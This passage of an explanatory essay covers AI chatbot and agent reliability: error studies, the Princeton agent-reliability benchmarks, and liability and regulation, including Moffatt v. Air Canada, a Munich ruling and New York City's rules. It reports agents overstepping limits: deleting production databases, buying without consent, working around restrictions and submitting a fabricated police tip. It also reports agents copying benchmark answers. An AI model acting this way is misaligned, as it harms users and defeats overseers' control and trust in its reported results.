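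The Washington Post ran a separate test, asking six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes frequent errors in more than 3,000 guides. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that wasn't on the ballot. In a guide for a Wyoming address, Claude put local politicians in federal races. In 48% of cases, the chatbots didn't identify the address's congressional district.

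The errors often came from websites that contained false information and appeared to be partly AI-written. An airline can avoid this source of error by searching only its own documents, but it still has to keep them complete and current.

Chatbots have probably got better at election questions since 2024, when expert testers judged about half of AI answers inaccurate in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. One model, Meta's Llama 2, claimed that Californians could vote by text message. The two studies used different questions and methods, so the drop from about 50% to 14% is only a rough indication of improvement.

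Chatbots can inform people well overall despite these errors. The British government's AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. But a voter who understands the issues can still miss the election if a chatbot gives them the wrong date.

### New York City's business chatbot

In 2023, New York City launched a chatbot on Microsoft's cloud platform to help business owners deal with the city's rules, as part of a wider project called MyCity. An investigation by the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY found in 2024 that it was telling people to break the law. Vice's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC’s troubled chatbot* reports that it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a form of federal rent support, and told business owners they could take a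 cut of their workers' tips.

The law covered both questions, so this bot had a real rule to find, unlike Cursor's. Its errors could have come from missing passages, misread passages or the model's guesses, and the business owner would see the same confident answer in each case.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reported that the city kept the chatbot running after the investigation. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had mentioned the Air Canada chatbot case on a panel and said, "That can't happen to government." Kim added that the city must not lose that kind of trust "even one time".

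Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and soon decided to close the chatbot, calling it "functionally unusable" and an example of waste. Building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Vice later reported that he had discontinued it. According to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), his government had started to embrace other uses of AI by July, and he faced calls both to expand them and to restrict them.

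## How inconsistency grows when the system takes actions

New York's chatbot could tell a landlord to break the law, but the landlord still had to act on the advice. An agent acts on its own output. The airline's refund assistant, for example, can look up a booking and cancel it.

To use a tool, the model writes a short instruction in a fixed format, such as a request for every booking under one email address. The software around the model, called a scaffold, runs the instruction and adds the result to the context. The model then writes its next instruction or a message to the customer. A refund might take ten steps, and each step depends on what the earlier ones added to the context.

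### How one early choice changes the later steps

Suppose a customer has two bookings to Lisbon, one for herself and one for her parents, and asks the assistant to cancel "the Lisbon flight". In one run, the assistant notices both bookings and asks which one she means. In another, it takes the first booking on the list, which is her parents'. Every later step can be correct in itself. The assistant reads the right fare rule for that booking, deducts €40, offers a voucher and asks whether it should cancel the flight to Lisbon. She says yes, and her parents lose their seats.

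A random draw, a rounding difference or a small change in her wording could make those two runs differ. Early guesses also cause trouble in ordinary conversations, but there a correct final message can still fix the mistake. After a cancellation, a correction may come too late because someone else may already have the seats.

Small error rates add up quickly over many steps. If each step is right with probability s, independently of the others, all n steps are right with probability sⁿ. The table below uses s = 98%. The last column shows the result if the agent notices and repairs three out of four mistakes before they matter, which would cut the error rate per step from 2% to 0.5%.

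| Steps | No mistakes repaired | Three in four repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% |

In real tasks, the steps aren't independent. Once the assistant has the wrong booking, getting the other nine steps right won't help, and an easy request may be easy at every step. The table still shows why repairing mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. Repair raises the success rate by about 13 percentage points over ten steps and about 41 over fifty.

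An agent can repair a mistake only if something reveals it. If the assistant mistypes a booking number, the airline's system returns an error and the assistant can try again. But the parents' booking returns valid data, so nothing in the context looks wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates transient errors, which a retry can fix, from persistent ones that come from a systematic blind spot. The paper leaves how fast errors build up over long sessions to future research.

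### The chance that every attempt succeeds

A stricter measure than average success, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. Rabanser and colleagues credit it to Yao and colleagues, who introduced the customer-service benchmark τ-bench in 2024. If an agent succeeds on task t with probability p(t), and its attempts are independent, then:

pass^k = the average over all tasks of p(t)^k

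Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is a useful measure for a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works, but not for a refund desk, which gets one attempt per customer.

Suppose two agents each average a 90% success rate across ten tasks. The erratic agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while the steady agent always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth.

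| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^2 | 81% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

If eight customers bring the erratic agent the same request, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets a wrong result. The steady agent fails predictably, like version A of the refund assistant. The erratic agent nevertheless scores higher on pass@8.

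The last row of the table comes from a formula that Rabanser and colleagues use for what they call outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, on every task. The steady agent scores (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 on nine tasks and (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1 on the tenth, so its average is 1. An agent that succeeds in half its runs of a task scores 0 on that task.

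A system that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent, so a consistency score means little without the success rate. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, completed only 20.5% of τ-bench's airline tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* results page.

A small number of runs also makes an agent look steadier than it is. In five runs, the erratic agent would succeed every time on 59% of tasks, and its expected score would be 0.71 instead of 0.64. The study's first preprint made agents look less steady than they were, because a mistake in its formula gave a score of zero to every task whose runs didn't all end the same way. Four readers pointed this out, and the published version uses the formula above.

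### How the Princeton study tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The oldest came out in March 2024 and the newest in May 2026. They scored each model on four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs end the same way, use similar actions and cost about the same.
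- Robustness covers whether the agent still succeeds after a rewording, a tool fault or a change of data format.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the breaches are.

Their overall reliability score averages the first three. They report safety separately, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

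One of the two benchmarks, τ-bench, closely resembles the refund desk. Simulated customers ask an airline's agent to book, change or cancel flights, and the agent has a written policy and tools that alter a database. A run succeeds only if the database ends in exactly the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the other 26. The second benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code.

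The team ran each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so any remaining variation came from causes such as rounding and server load. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. In other runs, they injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls, or changed the format of the data by renaming fields and turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM".

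After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the transcripts for rule violations, such as cancelling a booking without the customer's consent.

### Small gains in reliability over two years

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while open-ended web tasks can go wrong in more ways.

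Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. They tended to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. This could be serious at a refund desk, where an agent might cancel before reading the fare rule and getting the customer's consent, instead of after.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

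Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, lists 0.87 as the highest outcome consistency, averaged over both benchmarks. With five runs per task, this means about 14% to 20% of tasks had at least one run that ended differently from the others, depending on whether the runs split four to one or three to two.

The test conditions may have hidden some of the progress in consistency. The researchers couldn't set the temperature for reasoning models, so those ran on their default settings while the others ran at zero. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, which puts them at a disadvantage when compared with older ones.

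The agents' confidence ratings improved more clearly. Older models often gave high ratings to tasks they had failed, while recent models, especially Claude, gave ratings closer to their actual success rates. But ratings can match the average success rate without showing which tasks failed. The agents generally got better at telling their failures from their successes on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

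Even on τ-bench, every agent was overconfident. For most models, sending the airline assistant's least confident cases to staff would have worked no better than choosing cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modestly better than chance. More elaborate ways to estimate confidence exist, but the researchers chose self-ratings because a company that rents its model can easily collect them.

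Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but the faults were milder than the 20% rate suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The first retry succeeds 30% of the time, the second 50% and the third 70%, so only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reach the agent. If the tests ran this way, the agents saw errors on only about 2% of their calls.

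Rewording the tasks caused bigger differences between models. On τ-bench most leading models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several lost a lot. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the range of actions open to the agent. A reworded airline request on τ-bench still leads to a narrow set of valid actions, which limits the damage from a misunderstanding. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search on the open web and base all its later steps on the result. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly.

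Safety improved the most visibly. The safety score is one minus the product of the rule-breaking rate and the average severity of the breaches. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.55 on the airline tasks, while Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists scores of 0.96 and 1.00 on the two benchmarks. Serious breaches were rare. The most common breach for every model was a wrong charge or refund, which is the mistake a refund desk most needs to avoid.

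### How far the results apply

The dashboard had no newer models as of 25 November 2026, so it doesn't show whether models released since May have become more reliable. The last models added don't suggest a sudden change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

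Two benchmarks cover very little of what companies use agents for. With 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-4o's safety judgments may also contain errors, and the model is older than many of those it evaluated.

The team used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and a different one could change the results considerably. Princeton University's *HAL*, a wider leaderboard from the same group, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the CORE-Bench benchmark with Claude Code than with the team's own scaffold. After also correcting some grading errors, the team declared the benchmark solved. An airline would therefore have to test its own scaffold as well as the model it chooses.

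The researchers also had to fix their GAIA scaffold before publishing the final results. Agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy. Copying earned full marks for a task the agent hadn't done, so the team removed the answers from the folder and blocked common sites that hosted them.

### Whether more capable models will solve the problem

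One could argue that measuring reliability separately is a waste of effort, because reliability should improve as developers raise accuracy. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and 100% confidence is correct for every answer it gives.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but say current models are far from perfect. The most accurate agent on their dashboard succeeds 80% of the time, and they expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models are perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the erratic and steady agents do. An agent can also do well on a benchmark and then fail when a customer phrases the request differently.

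The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. High accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. With 99% average success, outcome consistency can't fall below 0.96, and pass^8 can't fall below about 92%. On the dashboard, the four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. The argument about harder benchmarks adds little to the reply, because a refund desk's work stays the same when researchers write harder tests, and a model that fails the next benchmark might still handle fare rules almost perfectly.

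But almost perfect reliability may not be enough at the airline's volume, where a 1% failure rate means 1,000 bad conversations a month. Companies will probably also give more capable agents longer tasks and wider permissions, so each failure could do more damage.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious each failure is. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. A company that compared only their success rates would miss this difference.

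### Two deleted databases

In 2025, Replit's AI software-building assistant deleted a production database, the live one that a business depends on, even though its instructions forbade this. Rabanser and colleagues also mention OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

The researchers argue that reliability tests could have given early warning of both. For Replit, the researchers would check whether the agent still obeyed the ban on deleting the database when the wording or the task changed, and how severe its errors were. This is a sensible test, but they proposed it in hindsight and didn't run it on Replit's assistant.

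On 24 April 2026, Cursor's programming agent deleted the database of PocketOS, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) describes PocketOS as handling reservations and payments for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Crane expected the agent to do a routine job in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, where mistakes shouldn't affect customers. According to his account in the AI Incident Database, the agent ran into an obstacle and decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. In nine seconds, that one command erased the live database and the backups stored with it.

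According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had run a command it didn't understand. The model generated this apparent confession in the same way as any other text, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong.

Railway said it had recovered the data and patched the outdated part of its system that had allowed the deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. If Railway's account is right, at least some of that loss was temporary.

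One wrong guess did this much damage because the agent could access live data and delete it immediately. Railway's patch blocks one way this could happen again, but the agent may still guess wrong when it meets another obstacle, so its permissions matter as much as its accuracy.

### Unintended actions at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, groups similar cases into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own browsing tool.

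Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, so Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Crane's account of PocketOS follows the same pattern. The way developers score agents may encourage this behaviour. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks gives an agent no credit for stopping at an obstacle, just as ordinary question tests give no credit for "I don't know". Persistence would then be an agent's version of guessing, though the link is only plausible.

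The best-known case in the report fits that pattern less well. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude filled in and submitted the form, saying it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

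Anthropic noted that the website didn't contain a description of the killer. Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions," according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

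So Claude could follow every item on that list and still do something Anthropic didn't want. Sending a tip is an obvious example task for a page with a tip form, and Claude had no real tip, so it made one up and sent it to a police website. A chatbot that invented the same tip would have misled only the person reading it.

The website recorded the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Philadelphia's police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

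Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". An airline can't cut off its refund assistant in the same way, because the assistant needs the live booking system to cancel a flight.

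## Which settings can tolerate an occasional bad output

An airline that connects its refund assistant to the live booking system has to accept some bad outputs. Whether it should connect them depends on how often bad outputs occur, how much harm each one does, how many people use the system, whether anyone checks the outputs before they take effect, and whether the airline can undo the damage.

### One failure rate in three products

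Suppose three products each handle 100,000 conversations a month, and each gives a bad output in 1 conversation out of 1,000. The first is a brainstorming tool that suggests product names, the second is the refund assistant, and the third tells patients how to take their medicines. Each produces 100 bad outputs a month. The expected loss is:

L = N × f × (1 − c) × S

N is the number of conversations, f is the failure rate, and c is the share of bad outputs that someone catches before they do harm. S is the average loss from each bad output that no one catches in time, after the company has fixed what it can. The values of c and S below are invented for illustration.

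| | Brainstorming tool | Refund assistant | Medication adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs a month | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share caught in time | 95% | 10% | 50% |
| Bad outputs that do harm | 5 | 90 | 50 |
| Average loss from each | €20 | €100 | €10,000 |
| Expected loss a month | €100 | €9,000 | €500,000 |

Someone who asks an AI tool for twenty product names expects to reject nineteen, so one terrible name does almost no harm. Users also want different suggestions each time, so variation is useful, though it would be a fault at a refund desk. The risk rises if a company prints the tool's first suggestion on 50,000 boxes without a trademark search.

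Customers asking for refunds catch few errors because they rarely know the policy. The airline can repair most of the damage with money, but the average cost of €100 per error covers very different mistakes. A misquoted fee costs €40, while a seat wrongly cancelled on a full flight may be impossible to get back. The airline might reasonably accept an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for quoting refunds but not for cancelling bookings.

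The medication adviser's €10,000 average assumes that 1 in 50 uncaught errors causes a serious injury costing €500,000 and that the others cost nothing. That means one serious injury a month. The failure rate would have to fall to about 1 in 56,000 for the expected loss to match the refund desk's. Many people would still object, because compensation can't reverse an injury such as kidney failure.

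### Aviation's target of one in a billion

Aviation regulators set some of the strictest failure targets in any industry. In their guidance for large aircraft, US and European regulators ask manufacturers to show that each catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable", meaning no more than about one occurrence per billion flight hours. Catastrophic here usually means several deaths and the loss of the aircraft.

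Regulators used accident records to set the limit for each catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft at one per billion flight hours. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they divided that allowance equally among an assumed 100 or so possible catastrophic failure conditions. At that rate, if 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, a particular condition should occur about once in 333 years.

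An AI failure rate per conversation isn't directly comparable with the aviation target, which is per hour and counts only disasters. If a conversation lasts six minutes, 1 bad output in 1,000 conversations is one per 100 hours. That is ten million times the aviation target, but it includes every bad output, even a misquoted €40 fee. If we count only serious injuries, the medication adviser in the invented figures above would cause one per 10,000 hours of conversation, which is 100,000 times the aviation target.

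Even that comparison is crude, because an aviation catastrophe can kill hundreds of people, whereas one bad answer usually harms one patient. Time is also a poor measure of exposure, because a patient may read a wrong dose in ten seconds and follow it for a month. Injuries per patient advised would be a better measure.

The aviation approach is more useful than its headline number. The guidance sets looser limits for less severe failures, about one failure per ten million hours for hazardous conditions and one per 100,000 hours for major ones. An airline could similarly set different limits for misquoted fees, wrong cancellations and medical advice, although proving that a system meets a very low limit is a separate problem. Aviation rules also forbid designs in which any single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. PocketOS's set-up would have broken this rule,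 because one command erased both the live database and its backups.

### Comparing the system with human staff

Human staff also make mistakes, and two employees may give different answers to the same customer. Refusing to deploy an AI assistant because it fails once in 1,000 conversations makes little sense if the people it replaces fail once in 100.

People in careful professions can make errors surprisingly often. In 2003, researchers who observed 50 US pharmacies reported 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions, or 1.7%. They judged five of those errors clinically important, which is about 1 in 900 prescriptions. Dispensing a medicine isn't the same job as advising on one, but the result makes it hard to call an AI failure rate of 1 in 1,000 obviously intolerable in healthcare. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how many of the failures would be serious.

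A fairer test is to give people and AI the same task, as the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel did in a 2025 field experiment with a recruitment firm filling customer-service jobs. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

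Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers. They were 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. These results came even though technical problems affected about 7% of the AI's interviews, 70 times the refund assistant's failure rate.

The result is good evidence that an AI system with frequent faults can outperform people on a routine service task. But these faults were easy to notice, and a recruiter reviewed each interview before the hiring decision. By contrast, the assistant's invented refund rules look like real ones, and customers receive them directly. The experiment also measured average outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the AI's worst interviews were worse than the recruiters' worst.

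The comparison also depends on what the AI replaces. Tessa's generative replies replaced prewritten ones, so comparing them with an average helpline worker's replies would miss the risk the upgrade added. An airline that replaces a phone menu with a chatbot should likewise compare the chatbot with the menu, which carried no risk of giving callers a made-up policy.

A single model can also repeat the same mistake with every customer. Suppose a storm leads 2,000 customers to ask an airline about the same refund rule. If 100 human agents handle equal shares of them, and each agent has a 5% chance of having misunderstood the rule, typically about five agents will be wrong and about 100 customers will get bad answers. A single model that has a 5% chance of misreading the rule, and reads it the same way for every customer, has a 95% chance of giving no bad answers and a 5% chance of giving 2,000.

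Both average 100 bad answers per storm, but the airline may be able to handle 100 complaints and not 2,000. However, staff may spot a shared error sooner and can correct every later answer with one change, while retraining 100 people takes weeks. Real models fall between the two cases because their answers vary from run to run.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company may have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes even if it decides that the chatbot makes fewer than its staff do. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. It describes what happened after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022.

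Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page stating that Air Canada wouldn't consider requests after travel. Moffatt also phoned an Air Canada employee, who gave a fare of about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterwards.

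Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare six days after the chat. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on the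 site.

Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer through the link. Air Canada hadn't explained why one page of its website was more trustworthy than another, or why customers should have to check one against the other. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

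The tribunal never established what technology the chatbot used, though people often describe this as a case of AI hallucination. Rivers relied on a general description of chatbots as automated systems, noting that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its own. The conversation took place 19 days before ChatGPT's release. A scripted bot could have given the same answer if an employee had written the rule wrongly, so the case is weak evidence about how often generative models invent policies.

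The technology made no difference to liability, since Rivers applied the same standard to a chatbot and a static page. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called the decision an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. But Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it to fellow legal scholars as a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

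Two defences remain possible after Moffatt. The standard was reasonable care, so a deployer that tests thoroughly and monitors well might persuade another tribunal that it met that standard, though Rivers didn't specify how much testing would have been enough. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't submit them, so the case doesn't settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would work.

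### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court went further in 2026 by holding Google liable for false answers in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The judgment, LG München I (2026), is dated 28 May, and Connor (2026) reported it on 12 June in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

On 20 January, someone searched Google for the name of a publishing house and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps and frequent name changes. A similar search six days later produced different accusations, including surprise invoices after phone calls that customers couldn't remember.

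The publisher and one of its subsidiaries argued that the overviews had mixed them up with unrelated companies. They sent Google a warning by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they used. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February.

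The court granted an injunction against most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It treated the overviews as Google's own statements instead of search results. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* groups the reasoning into three arguments:

- The overviews used their own words and structure. They answered the question, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do.
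- They contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. The source listed first didn't mention the publishers at all.
- If Google weren't responsible, the victims would have no adequate remedy, because they couldn't sue the owners of websites that had never made the claims.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally remove liability for it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

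Unlike the tribunal in Moffatt, the court didn't need to find Google careless, because this type of injunction doesn't depend on fault. It thought a duty to check might begin only after a complaint, but didn't have to decide this because Google had received complaints and still hadn't compared the overview with its sources.

Google said it would appeal and described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). It has some support from a Berlin court, which on 1 June rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges saw the summaries as processed information from other websites and thought users understood them that way. Grünecker finds this view closer to how AI search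 works. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* expects Google to cite the Berlin decision, although the two courts applied different areas of law.

The Munich reasoning seems stronger on these facts because the links didn't support the accusations. A reader can't trace a claim to a source if no source contains it. The reasoning would be weaker for a summary that accurately repeated a false article.

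An airline would find it even harder to defend its chatbot as a neutral index of other people's websites than Google would its AI Overviews, because the chatbot gives information on the airline's behalf about the airline's own rules. But the Munich judges also stressed that only Google could influence its AI and algorithms. An airline that rents a model has less control over it, and might try to recover some of its losses from the provider under their contract.

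Complying with such an order is also hard because, as with Tessa's generated advice, there is no stored sentence to delete. Google has to stop the model from making the banned claims in any wording, and could be fined each time it fails to do so.

### Insurers' exclusions

Companies usually insure against claims they can't predict, but since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI. The wording comes from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes policy forms that much of the industry uses. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for tools to deal with this emerging risk.

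Before that, many policies didn't mention AI. The law firm Fenwick explains that a policy for cyber incidents or software errors might have covered an AI failure by implication, which left insurers and policyholders unsure about the limits of the cover. The new exclusions remove some of that doubt, usually in the insurer's favour.

The exclusion is optional, so companies have to read their own policies. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that it applies to general liability policies and excludes losses "arising out of" generative AI. That wording is broad, and a dispute could easily depend on whether a loss arose from the model's answer or from the employee who acted on it. The insurer Berkley has introduced its own exclusion, labelled "absolute". Jones Day adds that cyber or property policies may still cover some AI losses.

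Insurers appear to be adopting the wording. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) quoted a lawyer who had seen them increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use three of the ISO forms. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. Neither article gives the share of policies that now contain such an exclusion.

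General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. They often wouldn't cover a refund dispute like Moffatt's even without the exclusion, so the exclusion matters more for the medication adviser, which could injure someone, and for a system that makes false accusations, as in Munich.

Shared errors may also help explain the insurers' caution. Insurance works best when losses happen separately, as house fires in different cities do. If 500 insured companies use the same model and an update makes it worse, they could all file claims in the same month.

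### New York City's proposed customer service rules

Most of this law applies after a customer has suffered harm. New York City wants to regulate the service itself. In October 2026, its consumer agency proposed rules that cover any company doing business in the city (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The mayor had already decided to close the city's own business chatbot, which was unreliable.

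New York City's proposed rules would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system and to offer them the option of talking to a person. If a chatbot couldn't meet a customer's request, the company would have to connect them to a human agent quickly, according to *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026). The system would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid irrelevant or incorrect information. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* says the rules apply when technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication, and that they cover old-fashioned phone menus.

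That last point makes sense because the city's complaint is about bad service, whatever technology delivers it. Samuel Levine, the agency's commissioner, accused companies of hiding behind technology to ignore complaints and "stymie refunds", and he worries that AI will make this worse.

A first violation would cost $525, a second $1,050, and any later one $3,500. The top penalty is more than four times Moffatt's entire award, even before converting the currencies. If each wrong answer counted as a separate violation, a refund desk with 100 bad conversations a month could owe far more in penalties than in refunds. If the city penalised only repeated or systematic failures, an occasional error would matter much less.

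The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, and Levine said companies would get a transition period after the rules took effect. His administration calls the proposal the first of its kind in the country. Several states already regulate chatbots, but Sundaram found that few if any of their laws focus on customer service.

For the airline, the right to a human agent is probably the most useful part of the proposal. It would let the customer with the volcano question talk to a person instead. It wouldn't help a customer who believed the invented sixty-day window, because they would see no reason to ask for one.

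### Medical devices and intended use

Medical device regulators can keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it is suitable for a particular job. In the US, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration judges intent largely from what the maker claims in its labels and advertising. A general chatbot that can answer questions about ibuprofen therefore isn't automatically a device, but the same model sold as a medication adviser for patients probably is.

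For most devices that need FDA review, the maker gets to market by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which includes having the same intended use. The maker normally has to return to the FDA before promoting a major new use. Intended use works much like a legally enforced operating limit, since the FDA reviews evidence for a stated purpose and patient group instead of approving a model for medicine in general.

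Generative models fit this system poorly because their outputs can go beyond the intended use even when nobody has changed the product. In 2024, FDA officials gave the example of AI scribes, which summarise a doctor's appointment but can add a diagnosis that nobody discussed. A scribe that does this is acting as a diagnostic tool, although its maker intended it for note-taking.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for all AI-enabled devices. The agency recommended plans for monitoring performance after release and asked makers to describe the intended users, the setting and the device's place in clinical work. These details matter for a generative product because a summary that is safe for a cardiologist may mislead a patient.

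In November 2025 the agency asked its digital health advisers about generative AI devices for mental health, none of which it had yet authorised. They mainly discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provides therapy to adults with depression. They also considered versions available without a prescription, where the same bad reply would be riskier because no doctor would be involved.

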